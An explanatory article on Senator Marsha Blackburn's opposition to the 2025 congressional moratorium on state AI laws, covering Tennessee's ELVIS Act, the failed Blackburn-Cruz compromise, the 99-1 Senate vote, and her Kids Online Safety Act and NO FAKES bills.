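# Senator Marsha Blackburn and the fight over the state AI law moratorium

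## The proposed moratorium and the Tennessee law it threatened

Marsha Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee and has been the state's governor-elect since November 2026. She served in the Tennessee senate from 1998 to 2002 and in the US House of Representatives from 2003 to 2019, then became the first woman to represent the state in the US Senate, according to Iowa State University's Catt Center. She sits on the Commerce and Judiciary committees and chairs a technology subcommittee of each, according to her biography in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Senator Marsha Blackburn*. Her constituents include the state's music industry, which is centred on Nashville and accounted for 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output, according to the Tennessee Governor's Office in *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024).

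In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws. Blackburn opposed it, then agreed to a five-year version, then abandoned that agreement. On 1 July she voted with 98 other senators to remove the measure. The state law she cited most often was Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a person's voice and likeness against unauthorised AI imitation.

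### Preemption through a budget bill

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption. Such a law usually sets its own rules, but the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without setting any federal rules in their place. Any replacement would have had to wait until a later Congress agreed on one.

The moratorium's sponsors put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, because that package was moving by budget reconciliation. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most contested bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, judges which provisions qualify.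 On its own, a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, so much of the drafting in June 2025 was an attempt to get around the rule.

The Byrd Rule does not apply in the House. Brett Guthrie, who chairs its Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first text on 11 May, and the committee advanced it three days later after an amendment to remove the moratorium failed (Hendrix, 2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that materially influences a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation, a definition that covers a good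 deal of ordinary software. Late changes exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, and the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different version on 5 June. He kept the ten-year term but made the ban a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service to places that lack it. Cruz's text, printed in full in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the programme and allowed grants for AI infrastructure. A state could in theory keep enforcing its AI laws, but it would be denied all BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could take back grants it had already awarded.

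This satisfied the parliamentarian, who cleared the provision on the weekend of 21 June, so it no longer needed 60 votes (Axios, 2025). By then Cruz had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still last ten years. He had also set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. Sources told Axios (2025) that this set-aside had helped the provision survive the review.

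### The quarrel over the larger fund

On 25 June Cruz published the revised text and described it as voluntary. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, said the pause would bind states only if they chose to take a share of the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, replied that all $42.45 billion was still at stake.

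The disagreement was over the word "obligated", which in federal budgeting means legally committed to a recipient, with payment to come later. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025) that the government had already obligated the old BEAD money to the states, so a condition on future obligations could reach only the new fund. But the states had not yet committed that money to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell pointed out in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the revised text also covered money obligated for the expenditures of "any other subgrantee", which would include those companies. The condition also applied to funds under "this section", meaning the whole BEAD statute.

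Her office gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million of BEAD money and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause before it could pass the $317 million on to broadband providers, even if it wanted no money from the new fund. If it refused, the federal agency running the programme could withdraw the grant and offer it again with the AI condition, or send the money to a state that had accepted that condition.

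Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, made Cruz's account harder to believe when he wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end the chaos of 50 different state laws. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), observed that an optional grant could hardly do that, whereas a threat to every state's broadband money could. The think tank opposed the moratorium on other grounds too, but Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers writing for the Institute for Law and AI, also thought a court would most likely apply the condition to the whole fund.

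The parliamentarian reopened her review and on 27 June allowed the provision only if its conditions applied solely to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz's side redrafted it the same day. The Center for American Progress judged that the new wording resolved nearly all of its concerns about the older $42 billion, except for one ambiguous phrase. Arnold and Bullock, however, said on 30 June that the problems they had found still applied. The risk to the older money had probably shrunk considerably by the time Blackburn and Cruz reached an agreement, but a cautious state lawyer could not have ruled it out.

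### The case for a moratorium and the case against

Supporters of the moratorium first pointed to the number of proposed state rules. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 state AI bills, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, and a company selling software nationally might have to comply with every one that passed. Cruz's committee argued that no single state should be able to set national AI policy, and that conflicting requirements would give China the lead in AI. It likened the state measures to the "command-and-control policies of Europe". Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the moratorium.

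Smaller firms made the argument about cost most forcefully. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a group representing startups called compliance with a patchwork of state regimes on a "paper-thin budget" a complete barrier to entry. The US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument for small businesses generally. Others wanted a pause so that Congress could write one considered standard before fifty states had established their own.

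This case has some weight, but the figure of 1,000 overstates it. Those were mostly bills, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which was sympathetic to the moratorium, put the number of laws in force at nearly 100. None of the statements that Cruz's committee collected estimated the cost of complying with those laws.

The opposition was unusually broad. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. The attorneys general called the proposal "irresponsible", as StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) reported. Their complaint was less about preemption as such than about preemption with nothing behind it. Nick Brown, Washington's attorney general, conceded that Congress has the power to override state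 AI laws but thought it should not do so while no federal protections existed. He listed what his own state stood to lose, including its laws on deepfakes of political candidates and on fabricated sexual images. (Cruz's Senate text had dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws.)

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, the Republican attorney general of Tennessee, accepted that older consumer protection laws might well fall under the moratorium's exceptions. But he said technology companies would argue otherwise whenever a product had an AI component, and states would have to fight the point in court. He also recalled how slowly governments had reacted to social media, and argued that ten years without enforcement would leave the public dependent on the companies' good judgment.

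The two sides disagreed mostly about whether Congress would soon pass a national AI law. If that was likely, a pause on state laws would do little harm. Blackburn had reason to doubt it, because she had been trying for years to get technology bills through Congress.

### What the ELVIS Act provides

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that Tennessee had long protected names and likenesses, but not voices, against unauthorised commercial use. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act added protection for voices. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July.

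Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), every individual, not only musicians, has a property right in the use of his or her name, photograph, voice and likeness in any medium. The law defines "voice" as a sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether it contains the actual voice or a simulation. The right lasts for at least ten years after the person's death, and after that it ends only if heirs or other holders don't use it commercially for two years.

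The act makes three kinds of conduct grounds for a civil suit:

- knowingly using a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise funds;
- publishing, performing or otherwise making available a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it;
- distributing an algorithm, software, tool or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise this.

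The second of these doesn't require an advertisement or a sale, so posting a fake song for free can be enough. The third covers those who supply the means of making a fake, not just the
person who makes it. A program built to imitate one named singer easily fits the description, but a general voice generator that can imitate anyone probably doesn't, because producing a particular person's voice isn't its primary purpose.

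The legislature mostly kept the remedies in the existing 1984 statute, whose rules on damages now cover voices too. Under the act, a company can now also sue to enforce a recording artist's rights if it has an exclusive contract for the artist's services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. In practice, these companies are record labels, which can better afford lawyers.

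The exceptions apply only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use. They cover news and sports coverage, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and fleeting or incidental uses. A film may also portray real people as themselves, unless its makers intend it to pass for an authentic recording in which those people took part and it does pass for one.

Blackburn made it sound more certain than it was that the moratorium would have stopped Tennessee from enforcing the ELVIS Act. The act never mentions artificial intelligence, and its first two prohibitions apply equally to a human impressionist. Cruz told Privacy Daily that his text did not affect the act "in any way" (*Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*, 2025). But the effect depends on the version of the text. The House bill and Cruz's first version listed three conditions for exemption with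 an "and" before the last, so, read literally, they exempted a state law only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. The ELVIS Act fails that test. The Senate Commerce Committee's text of 25 June added an "or" after the first condition, the one about purpose, which created a separate exemption for requirements imposed under "a generally applicable law". Most of the ELVIS Act could plausibly qualify for that exemption. The rule on tools, which creates liability for distributing an algorithm, would have been the hardest part to defend.

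### Blackburn's first objections

Blackburn objected to the moratorium on 21 May 2025, the day before the House vote, while chairing a hearing on deepfakes. Two witnesses had already criticised it, and Amy Klobuchar, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had named Tennessee's ELVIS Act as a law it would halt. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Blackburn calls the Tennessee law a first generation of her own federal bill on digital replicas, the NO FAKES Act, and then says that "until we pass something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium". She assumed that a federal law would one day override Tennessee's, and wanted that law in place before any moratorium.

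At a press conference she held with Cantwell, Skrmetti and Brown on 18 June, Blackburn argued that a reconciliation bill was the wrong place for such a measure and that the moratorium would keep Tennessee from implementing the ELVIS Act. She said ten years was too long to leave people exposed when someone could build "an entire virtual you" from a person's name, image and voice. She again agreed that the country needed a national standard, but said the states were filling the gap until one existed. She mentioned the Kids Online Safety Act among the federal bills that should advance.

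A week later, after a committee hearing on 25 June, Cruz called Blackburn into a side room. Broadband Breakfast reported that they were there for about 20 minutes. She would not discuss the meeting afterwards. The next day, Axios (2025) reported that she had privately offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions for certain state laws.

Cruz had good reason to listen, because the amendment to strip the provision needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Broadband Breakfast named three Republicans who had publicly opposed the moratorium: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Reason's account adds Rand Paul of Kentucky, bringing the total to four.

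## The deal with Ted Cruz and its collapse

On Sunday 29 June 2025, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new version of the moratorium. It would have lasted five years instead of ten and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and the use of a person's voice. Blackburn dropped her plan to file an amendment removing the moratorium, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). She said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Late on Monday she withdrew from the agreement, and before dawn on Tuesday the Senate removed the moratorium.

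Most of the objections on Monday concerned the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden". A state law in an exempted class would keep its exemption only if it dealt with AI without such a burden. Two lawyers who read the text on Sunday evening concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably lose its exemption under this condition.

### What the two senators agreed

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office posted the text as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. Like Cruz's redraft of 27 June, it tied the pause to the new $500 million fund. A state that took a share of the money could not enforce laws regulating AI for five years after the bill's enactment. Other states could in principle keep enforcing theirs. According to The Daily Signal, critics had already pointed out that California could afford to give up even its full $1.9 billion of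 broadband funding. If so, the pause might have bound poorer states but not California, whose laws its supporters complained about most.

Cantwell disputed that states would have a free choice. Her office argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the Commerce Secretary, who must approve each state's broadband plan, could reject any plan that left out the new money.

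The deal kept the separate exemption for requirements under a "generally applicable" law, which means roughly a law that doesn't single out AI, and this was where Blackburn won her changes. Cruz's text of 5 June, as TCAI printed it, had given a single example of a generally applicable law, "a body of common law", meaning judge-made law such as the rules on negligence. The deal kept that example and added laws on:

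- business practices that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly;
- children's safety online;
- sexual abuse material involving children;
- publicity rights, including control over the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

The burden condition came after this list. The text did not define "undue" or "disproportionate", or specify whether the state or the company would have to prove its case.

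The earlier drafts had no such condition. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published on Sunday evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) noted that the previous wording exempted generally applicable laws without any test of how heavily they burdened AI. They thought some laws on facial recognition and data protection might now lose their exemption. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, made the same complaint about common law and called the deal "dangerously worse than the original version" in that respect. The critics were right about the text. Blackburn had obtained a longer list of exempted laws, but every law on it now seemed to face the new test.

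### The deal applied to two kinds of state law

Suppose a company sells a program built to imitate one named singer, and the singer sues under the ELVIS Act's rule on tools. Under a literal reading of Cruz's 5 June text, the company has an easy defense, because the act does not qualify for an exemption from the moratorium. Under the 25 June wording, the singer can argue that the act is generally applicable, but the company would reply that software made to reproduce a particular voice is nearly always AI in practice.

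The deal helps the singer with that argument, because it lists protection of a person's voice as an example of a generally applicable law. But the company can now accept that the ELVIS Act belongs to an exempted class and still argue that the rule on tools burdens AI disproportionately, because almost everyone the rule affects sells AI.

Arnold and Bullock thought the company would probably win. They considered whether the burden condition applied only to common law, the last item on the list, which would have exempted the other classes without any test. They rejected this reading partly because a comma separated the condition from the whole list. They also noted that common law is general by nature and so unlikely to burden AI more than it burdens anything else, which made a special condition for common law alone odd.

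Their conclusion is stronger for the rule on tools than for the rest of the act. They wrote that laws like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", but the act's other two prohibitions apply just as well to a human impressionist. A court might find no special burden on AI in the wording of those prohibitions, but it might find one if it looked at who was likely to be sued. Six months later Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, was more cautious. He used the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that covers any technology but was passed because of AI, and wrote that no one knew precisely how a court would classify it.

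There was also some doubt about who counted as enforcing the ELVIS Act. The pause applied to states and their subdivisions, but the act relies largely on private lawsuits, so the singer could argue that no state was enforcing it. Cantwell's office assumed that the pause would affect private suits too. Companies might not have needed to wait for the Commerce Department to act against a state. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a company could probably use the pause as a defence when a state sued it, or ask a federal court for a ruling before being sued.

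A child-safety law for chatbots would have been harder to protect from the moratorium. Cantwell's office cited a Minnesota proposal to stop companion chatbot platforms from giving minors access for "recreational purposes". Cruz's earlier texts would have blocked enforcement of such a law for ten years in any state bound by the moratorium, because it restricts only AI systems. Under the deal, Minnesota could have argued that its law was exempt because child online safety is on the list. But the list consists of examples of generally applicable laws, and a company would have argued that a law about chatbots is not generally applicable just because it protects children.

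Even if Minnesota won that point, its law would still have to satisfy the burden condition, and the law's whole burden falls on AI. Much would then depend on the meaning of "disproportionate", as a New York proposal on the same page shows. The proposal would require chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information when users talk of self-harm. Complying would cost very little, so it would be hard to call the burden undue, but the burden would fall only on chatbots. The proposal would fail the condition if "disproportionate" means heavier on AI than on other technologies, but would easily meet it if the word means out of proportion to the law's purpose. Texas, Cruz's own state, had the same problem. It had approved legislation against using AI to create child pornography or to encourage self-harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation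 Ban* (2025), and that legislation targeted AI by name.

Supporters of the deal thought these fears were exaggerated. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the list only clarified an existing exemption, and that the burden condition would not undo it. The think tank instead expected states to stretch the exemption and regulate AI "without calling it such". This is plausible, since Minnesota could have improved its proposal's chances in court by rewriting it to cover every online service that offers companionship to minors.

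But R Street did not explain what the burden condition meant if the critics had misread it. Its argument also made the deal look worse for Blackburn, because if the list only restated what was already exempt, her only real gain was the shorter term, and she had accepted a new condition to get it.

### Monday's objections

The Senate met at 9 a.m. on Monday to vote on amendments to the budget bill, and the session ran through the night. That day Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Markey called the deal "a wolf in sheep's clothing". The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, quoted more than twenty organisations opposed to the new text.

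Advocates for the people Blackburn said the deal protected objected to it. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, complained that the senators had written the language without its input and released it late at night. A coalition of more than 130 organisations, many of them concerned with children's safety, wrote that recent state laws on algorithms "burden AI systems by design" and so fell outside the exemption. Songwriters of North America said the compromise would leave songwriters without adequate recourse when someone used AI to exploit their work or likeness. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that parents of children who had died also appealed to lawmakers to remove the moratorium.

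State officials had mostly stated their position before the deal. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had led 17 Republican governors in asking congressional leaders to remove the moratorium entirely, according to Government Technology. The deal shortened the moratorium instead of removing it. On Monday the National Conference of State Legislatures repeated its opposition.

Populist conservatives also objected. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, said on Bannon's programme that technology lobbyists had put a "'semi-truck sized' loophole" into the text. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the budget bill in May and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that she was among the members who now said they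 would not approve a final bill containing the AI language. The House had passed its version by a single vote, so the threat was serious.

Andrews also reported that TechNet, an industry trade association, defended the deal, saying a pause would help Congress build a national framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the burden condition might instead lead to so much litigation that companies would face a different kind of patchwork, with rules that depended on each court's decisions.

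The pressure was public and came from several sources within a day, but this evidence doesn't show which objection changed Blackburn's mind. Cantwell had collected many of the statements to defeat the deal, and most of them were addressed to senators in general.

### Blackburn's withdrawal

Blackburn withdrew from the deal "late Monday night", according to The New York Times, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *AI moratorium removed from 'Big, Beautiful Bill' in 99-1 Senate vote*. Cruz said at about four on Tuesday morning that the other side had backed out "a couple of hours ago". The earlier time fits better with the date of Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists as submitted on 30 June. Cruz did not give up at first. When Punchbowl News asked him about her decision, he answered, "The night is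 young", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

In her statement, Blackburn thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could allow large technology companies to keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework. When Axios asked whether she was negotiating further changes, a spokesperson replied that she now supported removing the provision.

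Blackburn gave two different reasons for withdrawing. The first was a drafting fault, which she and Cruz could have tried to fix by deleting the burden condition. The second was that Congress should pass the federal laws she wanted before it paused state laws. Redrafting could not have resolved that objection, because even a five-year pause with perfect exemptions would still have come first. She had taken the same position at the hearing on 21 May, departed from it in Sunday's agreement, and returned to it when she withdrew on Monday.

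Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), he said the agreement protected children and creative artists and would have passed easily. He said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" when they spoke the night before. He also told senators that "your word is your currency", a fairly plain rebuke to Blackburn. The opponents he listed were China, several Democratic politicians including Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, "transgender groups" and "radical leftwing groups".

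Cruz was right that outside opposition grew quickly, but his list does little to explain why a conservative from Tennessee would change her mind, because it left out the Republican governors, the child-safety groups, the songwriters and Bannon. Blackburn, who spoke next, came closer to naming the people who mattered to her. She agreed that there were "problems with the language" and regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had expressed concern.

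That remark is the best evidence that the objections influenced her, and it suggests that state officials and House Republicans mattered more than the Democrats Cruz had named. Anything beyond that is inference. She may have misjudged the burden condition on Sunday and understood it better once lawyers and campaigners explained it, or she may have understood it from the start and underestimated the political damage.

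### The vote of 99 to 1

Cruz still called up the agreed text in both their names, some hours after Blackburn abandoned it. He spoke, withdrew the amendment and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's own amendment by voice vote, saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". In a voice vote, senators call out together and nobody records how each one voted. The Senate had just handled an amendment on unemployment payments the same way.

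Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment read "Strike section 40012". Blackburn told the Senate that it had proved unable to legislate on emerging technology, and named two of her own unpassed AI measures, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act. She said it was the states that were protecting children and entertainers. She then requested the recorded vote that produced the count of 99 to 1. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) put the vote at around 4:30 a.m. The Congressional Record prints it under Monday, 30 June, because that day's session had not ended.

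Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. He had said on Sunday that his decision not to seek re-election gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but that doesn't explain why he voted to keep the moratorium.

Cruz voted yes. He gave no separate reason for his vote, but he had already proposed that the Senate adopt the amendment, and the deal that might have saved a shorter pause had collapsed. A no vote would have put him on record supporting the original ten-year version after he had conceded. Every other Republican except Tillis also voted yes, including John Thune, the Republican leader. Many of them probably reasoned the same way, since a vote to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing and could have been used against them at home.

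A better measure of the opposition is the number of senators who had committed themselves before the result was certain or had put their names to the amendment. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were united. Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson and Paul had opposed the moratorium publicly. Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment with Blackburn and Cantwell, and the Congressional Record lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor. That makes 53, enough to remove the provision but far fewer than the 99 who voted to do so. Some of the other 46 Republicans who voted yes may have shared the objections privately, but the roll call doesn't show which of them did and which, like Cruz, had accepted defeat. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) similarly concluded that a small Republican rebellion had been enough, given the party's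 slim majority.

The same count raises doubts about Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily. Without Blackburn, opponents would still have had as many as 52 votes to strike the provision. The Senate never voted on the five-year pause, so it is unknown whether all of them would have opposed it.

Senators could vote for the amendment without opposing preemption itself. It removed one section of a budget bill, and they could support it because they disliked the drafting, the use of broadband money or the absence of federal rules. Its two leading sponsors wanted Congress to legislate. Blackburn had asked for "federally preemptive legislation" hours earlier. Cantwell, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, said the result would allow senators to work on "a new federal framework" for AI. Hendrix (2025),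 in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, noted that Cruz might bring the moratorium back in a separate bill.

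## Her bills on children's safety and digital replicas

On 30 June 2025, the day she withdrew from the deal with Cruz, Blackburn filed an amendment that would have replaced their agreed text with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to the Congressional Record (2025). The Senate never voted on it. KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas that she sponsors with the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, were two of the federal laws she wanted Congress to pass before it limited what states could do.

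Both bills have bipartisan support, and Senate committees approved them in the summer of 2026, but neither had become law by early December. Blackburn has presented them as national standards, yet they would leave a good deal of state law in force, including the ELVIS Act.

### What KOSA would require

Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in February 2022, after five hearings with social media companies and advocates. The current version is a substitute text that Blackburn offered in August 2026. It covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use.

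These companies would owe minors a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) quotes the central phrase, which requires a platform to "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature". The harms are:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour;
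- depressive and anxiety disorders, if they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use;
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use;
- threats of violence serious enough to affect a major life activity;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the distribution, sale or use of drugs, tobacco, alcohol or gambling;
- financial harm caused by deceptive practices.

Suppose a video app autoplays clips, and the company can see from its data that many teenagers keep watching until three in the morning. KOSA would require the company to do what a reasonably careful company would do about autoplay, perhaps switching it off at night on minors' accounts. The company would not be liable for every teenager who stays up, but if it did nothing, it would be open to a claim that it had breached this duty.

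The bill would also require platforms to give minors the strongest privacy settings by default, let them and their parents turn off features such as infinite scroll, and undergo independent audits. Platforms would have 10 days to respond to a report of harm to a minor, or 21 days if they have fewer than 10 million monthly users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the bill.

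KOSA probably would not reach most AI chatbots. None of the services it names is a chatbot, and the Commerce Committee addressed chatbots in separate bills the day it approved KOSA, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. One of these, Cruz's CHATBOT Act, would require parental consent before a teenager could open an account and would make AI companies refer suicidal minors to crisis services. A chatbot inside a social network might count as one of that network's design features, but a companion chatbot sold as its own app does not clearly fall under KOSA. KOSA would affect AI mainly through the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

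### The dispute with the House

The Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved its own version that September (Congressional Research Service, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024), but the full House never voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in the next Congress, in May 2025.

On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of bills, by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package contains a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Platforms would instead need reasonable policies and procedures against four of the harms: violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and deceptive financial practices. The list omits eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression and anxiety.

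The House text would still require the video app to offer a setting that limits features encouraging compulsive use. Providing that setting would satisfy the rule, whereas the Senate text would also require the company to take reasonable care in designing autoplay itself. The House version also covers fewer services. It applies only to platforms whose main purpose is sharing material that users create, so it might not cover some games, messaging apps and streaming services.

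Blackburn and Blumenthal called the House bill a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Their criticism is fair about the duty of care but not about everything else. The House text gives parents and teenagers more control over direct messages, and it requires every platform to answer reports of harm within ten days. Its rules also apply when a platform "should have known" that a user was a minor, which is arguably a stricter test than the Senate's.

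Supporters of the House bill left out the duty of care because they thought it might violate the First Amendment. Its Senate supporters treat the duty as an ordinary safety rule. In a floor speech on 17 June, printed in the Congressional Record, one supporter argued that cars, toaster ovens and blankets must all meet safety standards and that only the "virtual space" has none. The speaker added that the White House had signalled support for the duty of care.

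The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on 5 August, when it had 75 co-sponsors. Blackburn told the committee, "We are going to get it signed into law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). On 30 September its supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. It was blocked by Rand Paul, who had opposed the AI moratorium alongside Blackburn.

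With 75 co-sponsors, KOSA should be able to get the 60 votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But that process takes floor time, and the Senate left for the midterm elections straight after Paul's objection. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that by 17 November online safety advocates were looking to the annual defence bill, but senators had put a different measure into it, on lawsuits by victims of child sexual exploitation. No Senate vote on KOSA had been reported by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and Blackburn will be leaving for the governor's office.

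### Objections to the duty of care

Paul said that the duty of care would "inevitably lead" to "the stifling of First Amendment protected speech". *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes this prediction approvingly. Paul also granted that the bill's authors wanted to protect children but predicted unintended consequences, repeating almost word for word the opening of a speech he gave in July 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024). David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that the government could define protected speech as dangerous to minors, and platforms would then have a duty to prevent harm from it.

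Blumenthal responds that KOSA is "content neutral" because it regulates how companies design their products (CT Mirror, 2026). He has said that neither the FTC nor state attorneys general could use it to sue over content.

This answers the objection well for autoplay, which keeps a teenager watching regardless of what the clips show, but less convincingly for recommendations. Suppose a girl searches for diet advice and the app recommends more and more posts that glorify starvation. The recommendation system is a design feature and an eating disorder is a listed harm, so the duty seems to apply, but the feature is dangerous here only because of what the posts contain. The company's cheapest precaution would be to stop recommending anything about eating disorders to minors, including posts by people who have recovered from one. The sponsors have narrowed the duty over the years, and the clause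 on depression and anxiety now requires a link to compulsive use, but the clause on eating disorders does not.

Ed Markey, who had joined Cantwell against the moratorium, fears that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people. After the committee vote, Senator Markey's office (2026) said the concern had grown because Trump's FTC was "viciously targeting trans kids". If the FTC considered material about gender identity harmful, it might not need to win a case, because some platforms would hide the material to avoid one. Some LGBTQ+ groups dropped their opposition after an earlier revision of the bill, but others still think it could cut vulnerable children off from services they need. Better drafting can reduce this risk, but the risk will also depend heavily on who runs the FTC.

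Critics also expect KOSA to lead to age checks for everyone. Both the House and Senate texts include a clause stating that they do not require platforms to verify ages. But a platform's obligations depend partly on whether it knows that a user is a minor, and under the Senate bill this includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A company that is unsure about its users' ages therefore has a reason to check them. Joe Mullin made this argument about the House package in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt. The Congressional Research Service also thought some companies might respond to either bill by checking ages. Others might avoid the checks by giving adults and children the same protections. Blackburn does not seem to object to age checks, since her spokesperson listed age verification among the provisions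 she wanted in a wider package.

### What the NO FAKES Act would create

Congress has considered four versions of the NO FAKES Act, beginning with a discussion draft in 2023, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Coons, Blackburn and their co-sponsors introduced the latest version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026.

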